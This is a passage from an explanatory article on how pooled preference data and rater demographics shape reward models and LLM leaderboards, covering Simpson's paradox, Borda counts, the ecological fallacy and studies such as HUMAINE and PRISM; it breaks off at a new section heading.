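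In both groups, Y does better against Z than X does. A reward model fitted to group one alone would give Y a 61% chance of beating X, and one fitted to group two alone would give Y a 69% chance. The model fitted to both groups' pooled data, however, gives X a 91% chance of beating Y.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. Group one prefers both X and Y to Z, and supplied most of the ratings of X. Group two likes neither, and supplied most of the ratings of Y. The pooled scores therefore depend more on which group judged each response than on the responses themselves.

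The developer could not detect the mistake from the fit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training minimises the mismatch between predicted and observed shares, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Here the scores reproduce both pooled shares exactly, so the mismatch is zero even though the scores are wrong about X against Y, a pair that nobody judged.

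The model infers that pair by multiplying odds. The odds of X over Z are 86 to 24 and those of Z over Y are 81 to 29, so the odds of X over Y are about 10 to 1. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) points out that this kind of inference becomes very sensitive when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 1. In its example, two models both give the intermediate response a 2% chance of beating the last one, but one model gives the first response a 99.99% chance of beating the intermediate one and the other gives it 98.01%. The inferred chance that the first response beats the last is then 99.5% in one model and 50.1% in the other.

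A single ranking of real votes can also hide opposing groups. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 language models from the comparison site Arena, formerly LMArena. A single Bradley–Terry ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of votes. Most decisive votes were cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models, though the paper gives the cancelled share as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. In separate rankings by language, the scores spread out much further, and Grok-4, which was among the top five overall, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages.

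Votes also cancel when two models are evenly matched, and Arena deliberately pairs models of similar rank, so cancelled votes alone are not Simpson's paradox. Some of the wider spread may be noise, because Moondra and colleagues included any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes on 52 models can easily produce extreme scores. Language groups showed more spread than random groups, which is better evidence that language matters, but it is unclear whether the voters differ or the models write some languages better than others. The data have no voter identities, so the analysis treats every vote as coming from a separate user.

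### What a pooled score measures

With two responses, a pooled fit reproduces the share of raters who chose each one, but with more responses, one set of scores has to account for many pairs at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what those scores mean when raters differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's country. The paper proves that the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives each response's average chance of beating the others.

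The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score must leave the loss unchanged. If raters compare every pair of $n$ responses equally often, this means that for each response $y$

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the Borda count, which comes from the raters' choices, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the identity to the mathematician Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's model.

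The Borda count can disagree with the majority. For example, the fifteen raters might also be shown a third answer, D′, a clumsier version of D. Everyone prefers D to D′, and the seven who prefer D to H also prefer D′ to H.

| | Against D | Against H | Against D′ | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 7 of 15 | 15 of 15 | **73%** |
| H | 8 of 15 | – | 8 of 15 | **53%** |
| D′ | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 | – | **23%** |

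H still beats both D and D′ by 8 to 7, but D now has the highest Borda count because it beats D′ so easily. The fitted scores give D a 65% chance of beating H, although only 47% of the raters chose D over H and none of them has changed their mind about the two.

If the developer keeps only the majority choice for each pair, H comes first again. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that this common step changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. The step can therefore decide which response the model is trained towards, even though it looks like data cleaning.

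The Borda count also does not directly account for how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and the pooled fit learns to leave it out. Suppose 20% of users would gain 10 points from the information and the other 80% would lose 1 point to the distraction. Including it would then gain users an average of 1.2 points, but they would vote against it four to one.

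They also show that the pooled fit avoids this problem and ranks responses by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions, if raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but not for a response that some people love and others hate. They warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous.

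Their experiment tested hidden context with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and the dataset recorded which criterion was used. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both, then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts written to trick a model.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
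|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was a compromise between two sets of instructions that it could not distinguish. The differences between the rows are composition effects, because each model learned from different ratings. Another model estimated a range of scores for each response and used a cautious value from the bottom of that range, which reduced the harmful rate to 13.4% with an accuracy of 66.2%.

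The Borda theorem is best read as a description of the goal of pooled training, because it assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. A real reward model is trained on limited comparisons and has to score new responses from features they share with old ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order to *every* rater, because the same weights must also fit all the other pairs. Reward models can also overstate a preference when raters are split. The formula implies a small gap between the two scores in such cases, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gaps were much like those for pairs on which raters agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

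### Which single reward is well defined

If the Borda count is the wrong goal, the obvious alternative is each response's average reward across raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a mathematical reason for choosing this average. They divide people into types, with one reward function per type, and ask which ways of combining the types' rewards give a definite ranking.

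Raters' choices reveal only the differences between scores, so no amount of data can determine the overall level of a type's scores. A sound method of combining rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever those levels are. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only an affine combination (a weighted sum plus a constant) does so. Weighting every person equally gives the average reward.

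The two groups from the averaging example show why judging each answer by its lowest raw score is unreliable when the groups' scores have no common zero point. If group one scores D at 4.60 and H at 0, and group two scores D at 0 and H at 1.39, the answers tie because each has a lowest score of 0. Adding 1 to both of group one's scores makes H win by 1 to 0, while adding 1 to both of group two's scores instead makes D win by 1 to 0. The average gap is +0.71 in all three cases. A max-min rule avoids this problem if it uses vote shares or gains over a fixed baseline, because these have a common zero point.

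The result also does not justify averaging the scores of countries or age groups. People of the same type share a reward function by definition, but people in the same country may not. If they disagree, the country's fitted gap is not the average of its members' gaps, and grouping people differently can change the answer, as it did for D and H above.

A developer also cannot find the average reward from anonymous ratings. In the same example, D's share of 47.65% could come from a uniform population with an average gap of −0.09 or from two opposed groups with an average gap of +0.71. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the error in estimating this average has no upper limit, even with two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons.

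Shirali and colleagues propose a partial remedy that needs little information about raters. Ordinary training treats the average of the logistic curve as if it were the logistic curve of the average. They add a correction for how much people vary:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is one person's score gap and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. Estimating the variance requires pairs of choices by the same person, but not that person's country or age. The correction is rough for groups as far apart as those in the example. The average gap of 0.71 predicts a share of 67% without the correction and 36% with it, while the true share is 48%.

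In principle, a developer with labels from every type of person can recover the average reward exactly. But if there are more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on the raters' choices must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and average them, which takes more compute and storage.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. A reward model that ignored the types agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained only on pairs where all three types agreed scored 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Both gains were 4.3 percentage points, but in this test the ordinary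 method was already right on most pairs.

### The responses that happen to be in the data

The Borda count depends on which other responses raters see, so the target can change even when the raters stay the same. One example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of user and three responses.

| | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
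| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the responses that developers sample for comparison, and the other two are equally common, the pooled fit ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first. Response 2 beats response 1 in only 50.2% of comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57%, while response 2 beats response 3 in 52%. A few more comparisons with response 3 are therefore enough to change which response ranks first. The average reward favours response 2 in both cases.

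Such close contests may be rare. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%), which suggests that most rankings are fairly stable. But the options were answers such as "very likely" to a question about buying an electric car, so the figures may not carry over to choices between chatbot responses.

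Language models make uneven sampling likely, because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response hardly changes any scores, and they prove that the standard fit lacks this property. The fifteen raters were an extreme case, because all of them preferred D to its copy. If they had split evenly between D and D′, H would have stayed ahead, with a Borda count of 53% to D's 48%.

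To correct this, they weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A near-copy then mostly shares the weight of the original. They tested this on descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played the raters. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art did after they added near-copies. The weighted scores barely changed. They built the data to show the problem, so the test does not indicate how common it is. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance between responses, so the developer still faces a version of the geographers' problem of where to draw the boundaries.

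This complicates comparisons between groups of raters. If Indian raters see many versions of one answer and American raters see many versions of another, the reward models trained on their ratings may differ even if the two groups have identical preferences.

### Raters who submit more comparisons

Uneven participation changes the target more directly, through a composition effect. If one of D's seven supporters rates the same pair three times and everyone else rates it once, D leads 9 to 8.

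The imbalance can be much larger in practice. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each, and every comparison counted equally. Such a small group can't represent a country or an age band, even if its members are labeled by country and age.

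Public voting sites spread the work more widely. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. It calls this broad engagement, though the 62% of users who cast ten votes or fewer supplied at most about 40% of the total.

A developer can give raters equal weight by averaging each person's loss before adding them up:

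$$L=\sum_{a}\frac{1}{m_a}\sum_{i=1}^{m_a}-\log\sigma\big(r(x_{ai},y_{ai}^+)-r(x_{ai},y_{ai}^-)\big)$$

Here $m_a$ is the number of comparisons by rater $a$. The drawback is that someone who made one careless choice counts as much as someone who made a thousand careful ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting raters by how consistent their answers are, which would reduce the influence of careless raters but also of undecided ones.

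The reversal between X and Y occurred even though both groups submitted 110 comparisons and so had equal weight overall. To prevent it, the developer would have had to balance the groups separately for each pair. With the groups weighted equally in each column of the table, X beats Z 47.5% of the time and Y beats Z 55% of the time, so Y ranks above X, as it does within each group.

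## Whether group labels describe individual raters

Balancing groups, weighting them or fitting a reward model to each requires labels such as a rater's country or age. Group averages are a poor guide to how well a label predicts one rater's preferences, because a pattern among groups can weaken or even reverse among the people in them.

### Correlations among places and among people

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) used 1930 US census figures on literacy for 97 million people aged ten and over. He correlated illiteracy with race and with birthplace, first across individuals and then across states and regions.

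| | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black population and illiteracy | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign-born population and illiteracy | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Illiteracy was almost perfectly correlated with race across regions but only modestly across individuals. Its correlation with foreign birth was negative across regions but positive across individuals. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to live where illiteracy was low overall. An analyst who had only the regional percentages might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. That mistake is an example of the ecological fallacy, inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only between groups.

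Regional totals for two traits don't show how many people have both. In New England, 76,000 people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals are consistent with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000, and the actual number was about 4,000. A correlation across regions uses only the totals, so it misses the covariance within each region. Robinson concluded that such correlations cannot replace correlations across individuals. He also argued that they normally get stronger as regions are merged, which was true of his census data but not of the random maps of Iowa.

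Group membership can matter even when it explains little of the variation between individuals. Robinson's correlation of 0.203 means that race accounted for only about 4% of the individual variation in literacy, but 16.3% of Black people were illiterate, six times the rate of 2.7% among white people. The individual correlation also depended on where people lived. In the Middle Atlantic region the two rates were almost equal, at 3.7% and 3.5%. Across the five regions that include the South, where states segregated schools by law, they were 19.2% and 2.9%. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers who later reanalyzed the data accepted Robinson's calculations but thought that other scientists had read too much into them.

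### Predicting raters from their labels

Demographic labels for raters can lead to the same mistake. If women rate some kinds of comment as toxic more often than men do, a developer may expect the label "woman" to help predict how a particular woman will rate. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this expectation on 111,780 toxicity ratings of social media comments. The 5,002 raters all lived in the United States and had each rated about 22 comments.

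The baseline model had a shared language model that processed the comment, followed by a separate layer for each rater, trained on that rater's ratings. A second version added a layer for each demographic group between the two. A third had the same group layers, but with raters shuffled randomly among the groups. If the second version beat the baseline but not the third, the gain would come from the model's extra capacity, not from the demographic labels.

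| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic ratings. Using real groups did not improve scores by a statistically significant amount over either alternative, for these raters or for groups based on education or sexual orientation. The shuffled version had the highest average score for most groups.

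The baseline had already learned from each rater's own ratings, so the experiment shows only that labels gave no detectable benefit beyond those ratings. Labels might still help with raters who have no earlier ratings, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that labels can serve as base rates. They also expect labels to matter more when the comments concern the raters' own groups. Earlier research found, for example, that LGBTQ raters tend to judge homophobic comments as more toxic than other raters do.

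A second study, *Beyond Demographics*, did include raters without a history. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of prediction layer that reward models use. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

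When the test raters had also appeared in training, the four attributes improved predictions, but the rater's ID improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. When the test raters were new, neither helped appreciably. The model had never seen the new raters' IDs, so those couldn't have helped, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to rate.

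The earlier gain came mainly from raters whose combination of four attributes was unique, so that the attributes worked as a substitute for the ID. Raters with common combinations showed no consistent improvement.

Studies disagree about how much group labels help predict individual ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic attributes improved these predictions, while rater IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone. But in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), a regression on demographic and similar variables explained less than 10% of the variance in many annotation tasks.

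A rater's earlier ratings are usually more informative than their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the raters in each of six datasets and tested them on the other half. They compared demographics with examples of the rater's earlier ratings and with a "value profile", a description of the rater's values that a language model wrote from those examples. The examples helped most. On the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the examples' useful information. Demographics generally added little, except on American opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted answers well.

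In PRISM, one of the two smaller datasets, raters compared chatbot responses, so it is the closest of the six to the data used to train reward models. But it has only about 8,000 ratings, so its results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters by value profile, and this grouping predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. With only two groups, it kept 60% of the useful information about raters in a set of toxicity ratings and 51% in the opinion surveys. It worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. In practice, though, a developer needs some of a person's ratings before assigning them to a group.

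Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, offer one explanation for the conflicting findings about demographics. They ran regressions on four datasets of harmful language. In the two they analysed in full, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier study of the same offensiveness data had found such effects, but it had not accounted for each rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Otherwise, fifty ratings from one woman who rates severely can look like fifty independent pieces of evidence about women.

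Combinations of characteristics mattered more. Older raters reacted more strongly to comments with many hateful words. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, so these differences could partly cancel out in a comparison by age alone.

Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the raters in a third dataset, which covered several countries, into two halves with similar backgrounds. The only characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves was how much importance raters attached to protecting vulnerable people. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. However, the regressions by Maurer and colleagues pushed small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they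 may have missed some real demographic differences.

### Variation in values between and within countries

Most of the prediction studies used American raters, so they reveal little about countries. Research on values covers many more countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that measured four values from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, including individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Depending on the value, 16% to 21% of the variation lay between countries and the rest within them. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power.

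Even 16% to 21% probably overstates how well a country label describes one person, because each data point was the average of a sample, and averaging removes most of the differences among the people in it. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's original survey in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in answers. Hofstede himself reported 4.2%.

Using sample averages also weakens their conclusion that age and gender are poor ways to group values. They had no data on individual men and women, so they compared samples that were mostly male, mixed or mostly female. Drawing conclusions about men and women from those samples risks the fallacy Robinson described.

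Differences between countries can also be small because people everywhere broadly agree. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most across three datasets, the largest with nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. Only the values associated with conformity seemed suitable for measuring a shared culture.

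Grouping raters by country can still be useful. People in the same country often share schools, political institutions and media, and Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best grouping for language and customs. A developer who wants raters to judge advice about tenancy law or wedding etiquette probably needs people who know the country, even if their values vary widely.

*Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) used statistics to argue that countries are meaningful cultural units. The study took average answers to questions about values in regions of 28 countries and grouped similar regions with a clustering method. If national culture were unimportant, the clusters should have cut across borders. *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) reports that 58 of the 64 African regions (90.6%) clustered with the rest of their country.

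Van Pinxteren objects that regional averages can hide ethnic differences. Two regions with the same ethnic mix will have the same average, however much the ethnic groups differ. A new analysis of 187 ethnic and language groups in 26 African countries found that 67.4% clustered by country. For the five countries that appeared in both studies, the figure was 87% for regions and 63% for ethnic and language groups. The studies also used different surveys and questions, so the switch from regions to ethnic and language groups may explain only part of the difference.

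Regional averages can cluster by country even when a person's country is a poor guide to their answers. Suppose country explains only 4% of the variance among individuals, regions within a country do not differ, and each regional average comes from 100 people. Averaging leaves the 4% between countries unchanged but divides the other 96% by 100, reducing it to 0.96%. Country then accounts for 4/4.96, or 81%, of the variance among regional averages.

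### Weak labels that change the target

A group label can determine the preference target even if it explains only 4% of the variance in raters' choices. Suppose raters come from two groups of equal size, and 60% of group one and 40% of group two choose response A over response B. The majority choice is then A in group one and B in group two. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as 0, the total variance is 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.01, or 4% of the total.

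A rater's group only weakly predicts their individual choices. Knowing the group raises the chance of guessing a rater's choice correctly from 50% to 60%. Two randomly chosen raters from the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two from different groups.

Now suppose the developer recruits 70% of the raters from group one and 30% from group two. The share who prefer A becomes

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$$

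With the opposite mix, the share is 0.46. The target changes from A to B, although neither group has changed its views. With the same weak penalty as in the nine-rater example ($\beta=0.1$), the trained model would give A 83% of the time with the first mix and 17% with the second.

The prediction studies are therefore compatible with the arithmetic of the total. A small tendency is easy to miss in one person's choices, but it adds up over thousands of ratings. Changing group one's share of the raters by 40 percentage points, when the gap between the groups is 20 points, shifts the total by 8 points (0.4 × 20). A shift of this size reverses the preference that the model is trained towards only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other preferred A, the gap would be the same, but A would win with any mix of raters.

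Changing the mix of raters is a composition effect. Partition effects, which come from dividing the same raters differently, can arise from even weaker labels. Suppose 52%, 52% and 40% of raters in three large groups of equal size prefer A to B. B wins a pooled vote because only 48% of all raters prefer A, but A wins two to one if each group has one vote. Group membership explains only about 1.3% of the variance in individual preferences in this example. Grouping the same people by birthday instead would almost certainly give B all three votes.

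A developer still has to establish that a weak tendency is real. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have a given preference, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 raters in each group. With ten in each group, the standard error is about 22 points, larger than the gap itself. Collecting more ratings from the same ten people reduces the error only up to a point, because it comes partly from which people the developer happened to recruit.

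### When an average stands in for every member

The opposite error is to find a real difference between groups and then assume every member shares their group's average view. If a developer gave response A to everyone in group one above, 40% of them would get the response they liked less.

Averages can be even more misleading when combined. Suppose 60% of raters in a country prefer direct answers and 60% prefer an informal tone. The share who want both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If 60% also prefer short answers, the share who want all three could be as low as zero. The separate percentages don't determine these shares, just as New England's totals didn't determine how many Black residents were illiterate.

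Equal averages can also conceal different opinions. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, describe a comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, both groups averaged 0.375. The men gave only the neighbouring ratings of 0.25 and 0.5, while two women gave the lowest possible rating, one the middle rating and one the highest. (Four people are far too few to reveal anything about men or women in general.)

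The problem also arises when developers ask a language model to judge a text as a member of some group would. For the comment above, Llama 70B, given a woman's profile, put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating and almost none on the highest. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models in this way on 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated, and compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the group's actual spread.

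Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. With a profile, the instruction-tuned models moved closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The profiles seemed to have little effect on average across all groups, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

A model can correctly predict the overall share of people who prefer an option and still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of people preferring option A in one and 20% in the other. If a model reverses the two figures, its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points. They regard demographic labels as most defensible for defining and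 auditing a reference population, and warn against assuming that a group has one standard viewpoint.

To detect these errors, developers need respondent-level data, which link each rater's labels to all of that rater's choices. With these data, a developer can regroup the same ratings, measure the disagreement inside each group and count how many members hold the combination of views that the averages suggest. A group average of 60% for A could mean that every member chooses A for about 60% of similar prompts, or that 60% of members always choose A and the rest never do. Developers can distinguish these cases only if they have repeated choices from each person, and even those vary a little because people are not perfectly consistent. Respondent-level data are sensitive, since age, gender, race and education were enough to single out some of the raters in *Beyond Demographics*.

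## What changes when raters are divided by country or demographic group

Several research teams have recorded raters' demographics alongside their choices, then compared the groups' preferences or trained a separate model on each group's ratings. Most of these experiments change whose ratings count, so they show composition effects. A few come closer to keeping the same ratings and changing only how they are grouped.

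### One set of ratings divided three ways

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models from 2025. All three authors work at Prolific, which recruited the participants. Each participant picked a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. After at least three turns, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie.

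Prolific recruited people in the US and UK to fill 22 strata. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, and there were three political groups in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them.

A single statistical model then estimates a ranking for every group. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties. Each language model has a general skill $\theta$ and an adjustment $u$ for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. For a given rater, the advantage of model A over model B is

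$$\eta=(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[(u_A^{\text{age}}+u_A^{\text{eth}}+u_A^{\text{pol}})-(u_B^{\text{age}}+u_B^{\text{eth}}+u_B^{\text{pol}})\Big]$$

and the odds of choosing A rather than B are $e^{2\eta}$. Suppose A and B have equal skill, but A's age adjustment is 0.3 above B's for the youngest raters and 0.3 below it for the oldest. If a tenth of comparisons end in a tie, the youngest raters choose A 53% of the time and B 37% of the time, and the oldest do the reverse. The fit pulls adjustments towards zero when there is little evidence for them, so small samples are less likely to produce wild rankings.

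The table shows the average distance between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

| Raters divided by | Groups | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 in each country | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 3 in the US, 5 in the UK | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 4 in each country | 1.3 places |

Model rankings can differ widely with raters' age. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older raters than with younger ones. Older raters also declared ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest.

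Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age groups may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things.

Comparing the three rows is close to a test of zoning, because switching from age to ethnicity keeps the same people and the same choices and changes only how the people are grouped. Age bands separate people who prefer different models more than ethnic groups do, so in the covariance equation, more of the disagreement lies between age groups than between ethnic groups.

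But changing the dividing lines also changes the number of groups, so the comparison mixes zoning and scale effects. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) divides survey respondents by political ideology and along eight other lines, and measures how closely mixtures of language models can match each group's opinions. Matching every group becomes harder as the number of groups grows. In HUMAINE, this would tend to make the shift for age smaller, because age has the fewest groups, yet age shows the largest shift.

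Group sizes also affect the average shift. HUMAINE's overall ranking weights groups by their census shares, so a group that makes up most of the population will usually have a ranking close to the overall one. White raters are the majority, which lowers the average shift for ethnicity. The cleanest comparison would be between age and politics in the US alone, where each has three groups, but the published averages combine the two countries.

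Petrova and colleagues also did not give each group a vote and then combine the votes, so HUMAINE does not show a partition effect on a preference target. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older groups in both countries, so it would probably win a vote by age band as well as the overall ranking. Changing the grouping could more easily reorder the models below it, whose scores are closer together. Training a model only on the youngest raters' choices would produce a composition effect.

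Dividing the raters by age, ethnicity and politics at once would give 36 groups in the US and 60 in the UK. Petrova and colleagues decided against this because the median group would have only 105 observations. Their model instead adds up the separate effects of each characteristic, as if being older made the same difference to a Democrat as to a Republican.

They checked this assumption using tie rates. In the US, interactions between age and politics explained only 7% of the variation among cells. Interactions between politics and ethnicity explained 41% in the US and 50% in the UK, but the differences in tie rates were smaller than these shares might suggest. No US cell was more than 2 percentage points from the rate predicted by adding the separate effects of each characteristic. The largest gap in the UK was 8.5 points, but some cells there were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for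 example, accounted for only 26 observations. Tie rates also measure only how often people were undecided, not which models they preferred.

Wu and Bodhwani describe the same trade-off between detail and sample size. They recommend reporting cell sizes and comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions. They also suggest looking at questions on which groups agree, because a model that shows group differences there amplifies stereotypes.

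### Whose sample picks the model

HUMAINE does not report an average shift by country. The PRISM dataset covers many more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening message and rated each on a sliding scale, which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

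Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These differences arise because each regional ranking counts different people.

Chance probably explains some of the changes in rank. Kirk and colleagues highlighted each model's largest rise and fall, which are more striking than its typical changes. When they ranked the models using random samples of 100 participants, the top ten had fairly similar chances of being the collective favourite. A regional ranking based on a small sample could therefore differ from the overall one even if people in that region had preferences similar to those of participants overall.

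Topics also affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But topics can't explain all the disagreement, because people who asked nearly identical questions still preferred different responses.

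Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew many samples of participants, varying in size and background. For each sample, they picked the model with the highest average rating and measured how well it suited a wider population. They chose among finished models and did not train any.

Larger samples usually chose better models. All-male samples tended to choose models that suited the US population less well than those chosen by representative samples of the same size.

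Samples of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better models for the US population as a whole than representative samples of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. One possible reason is that white people made up most of the population over which satisfaction was averaged. An all-white sample may identify the majority's favourite more reliably because it includes fewer people with other preferences. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-white sample and not notice that it left non-white participants less satisfied.

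This clearly shows a composition effect, since only the people choosing changed, while the models and the population stayed the same. It also shows the limits of choosing a single model, because even the most popular of the four had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first choice.

PRISM did not test for a partition effect, but Kirk and colleagues warn that "alternative divisions of the data may yield different outcomes". This describes the zoning problem, though they do not use that term.

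### Training on one group's ratings

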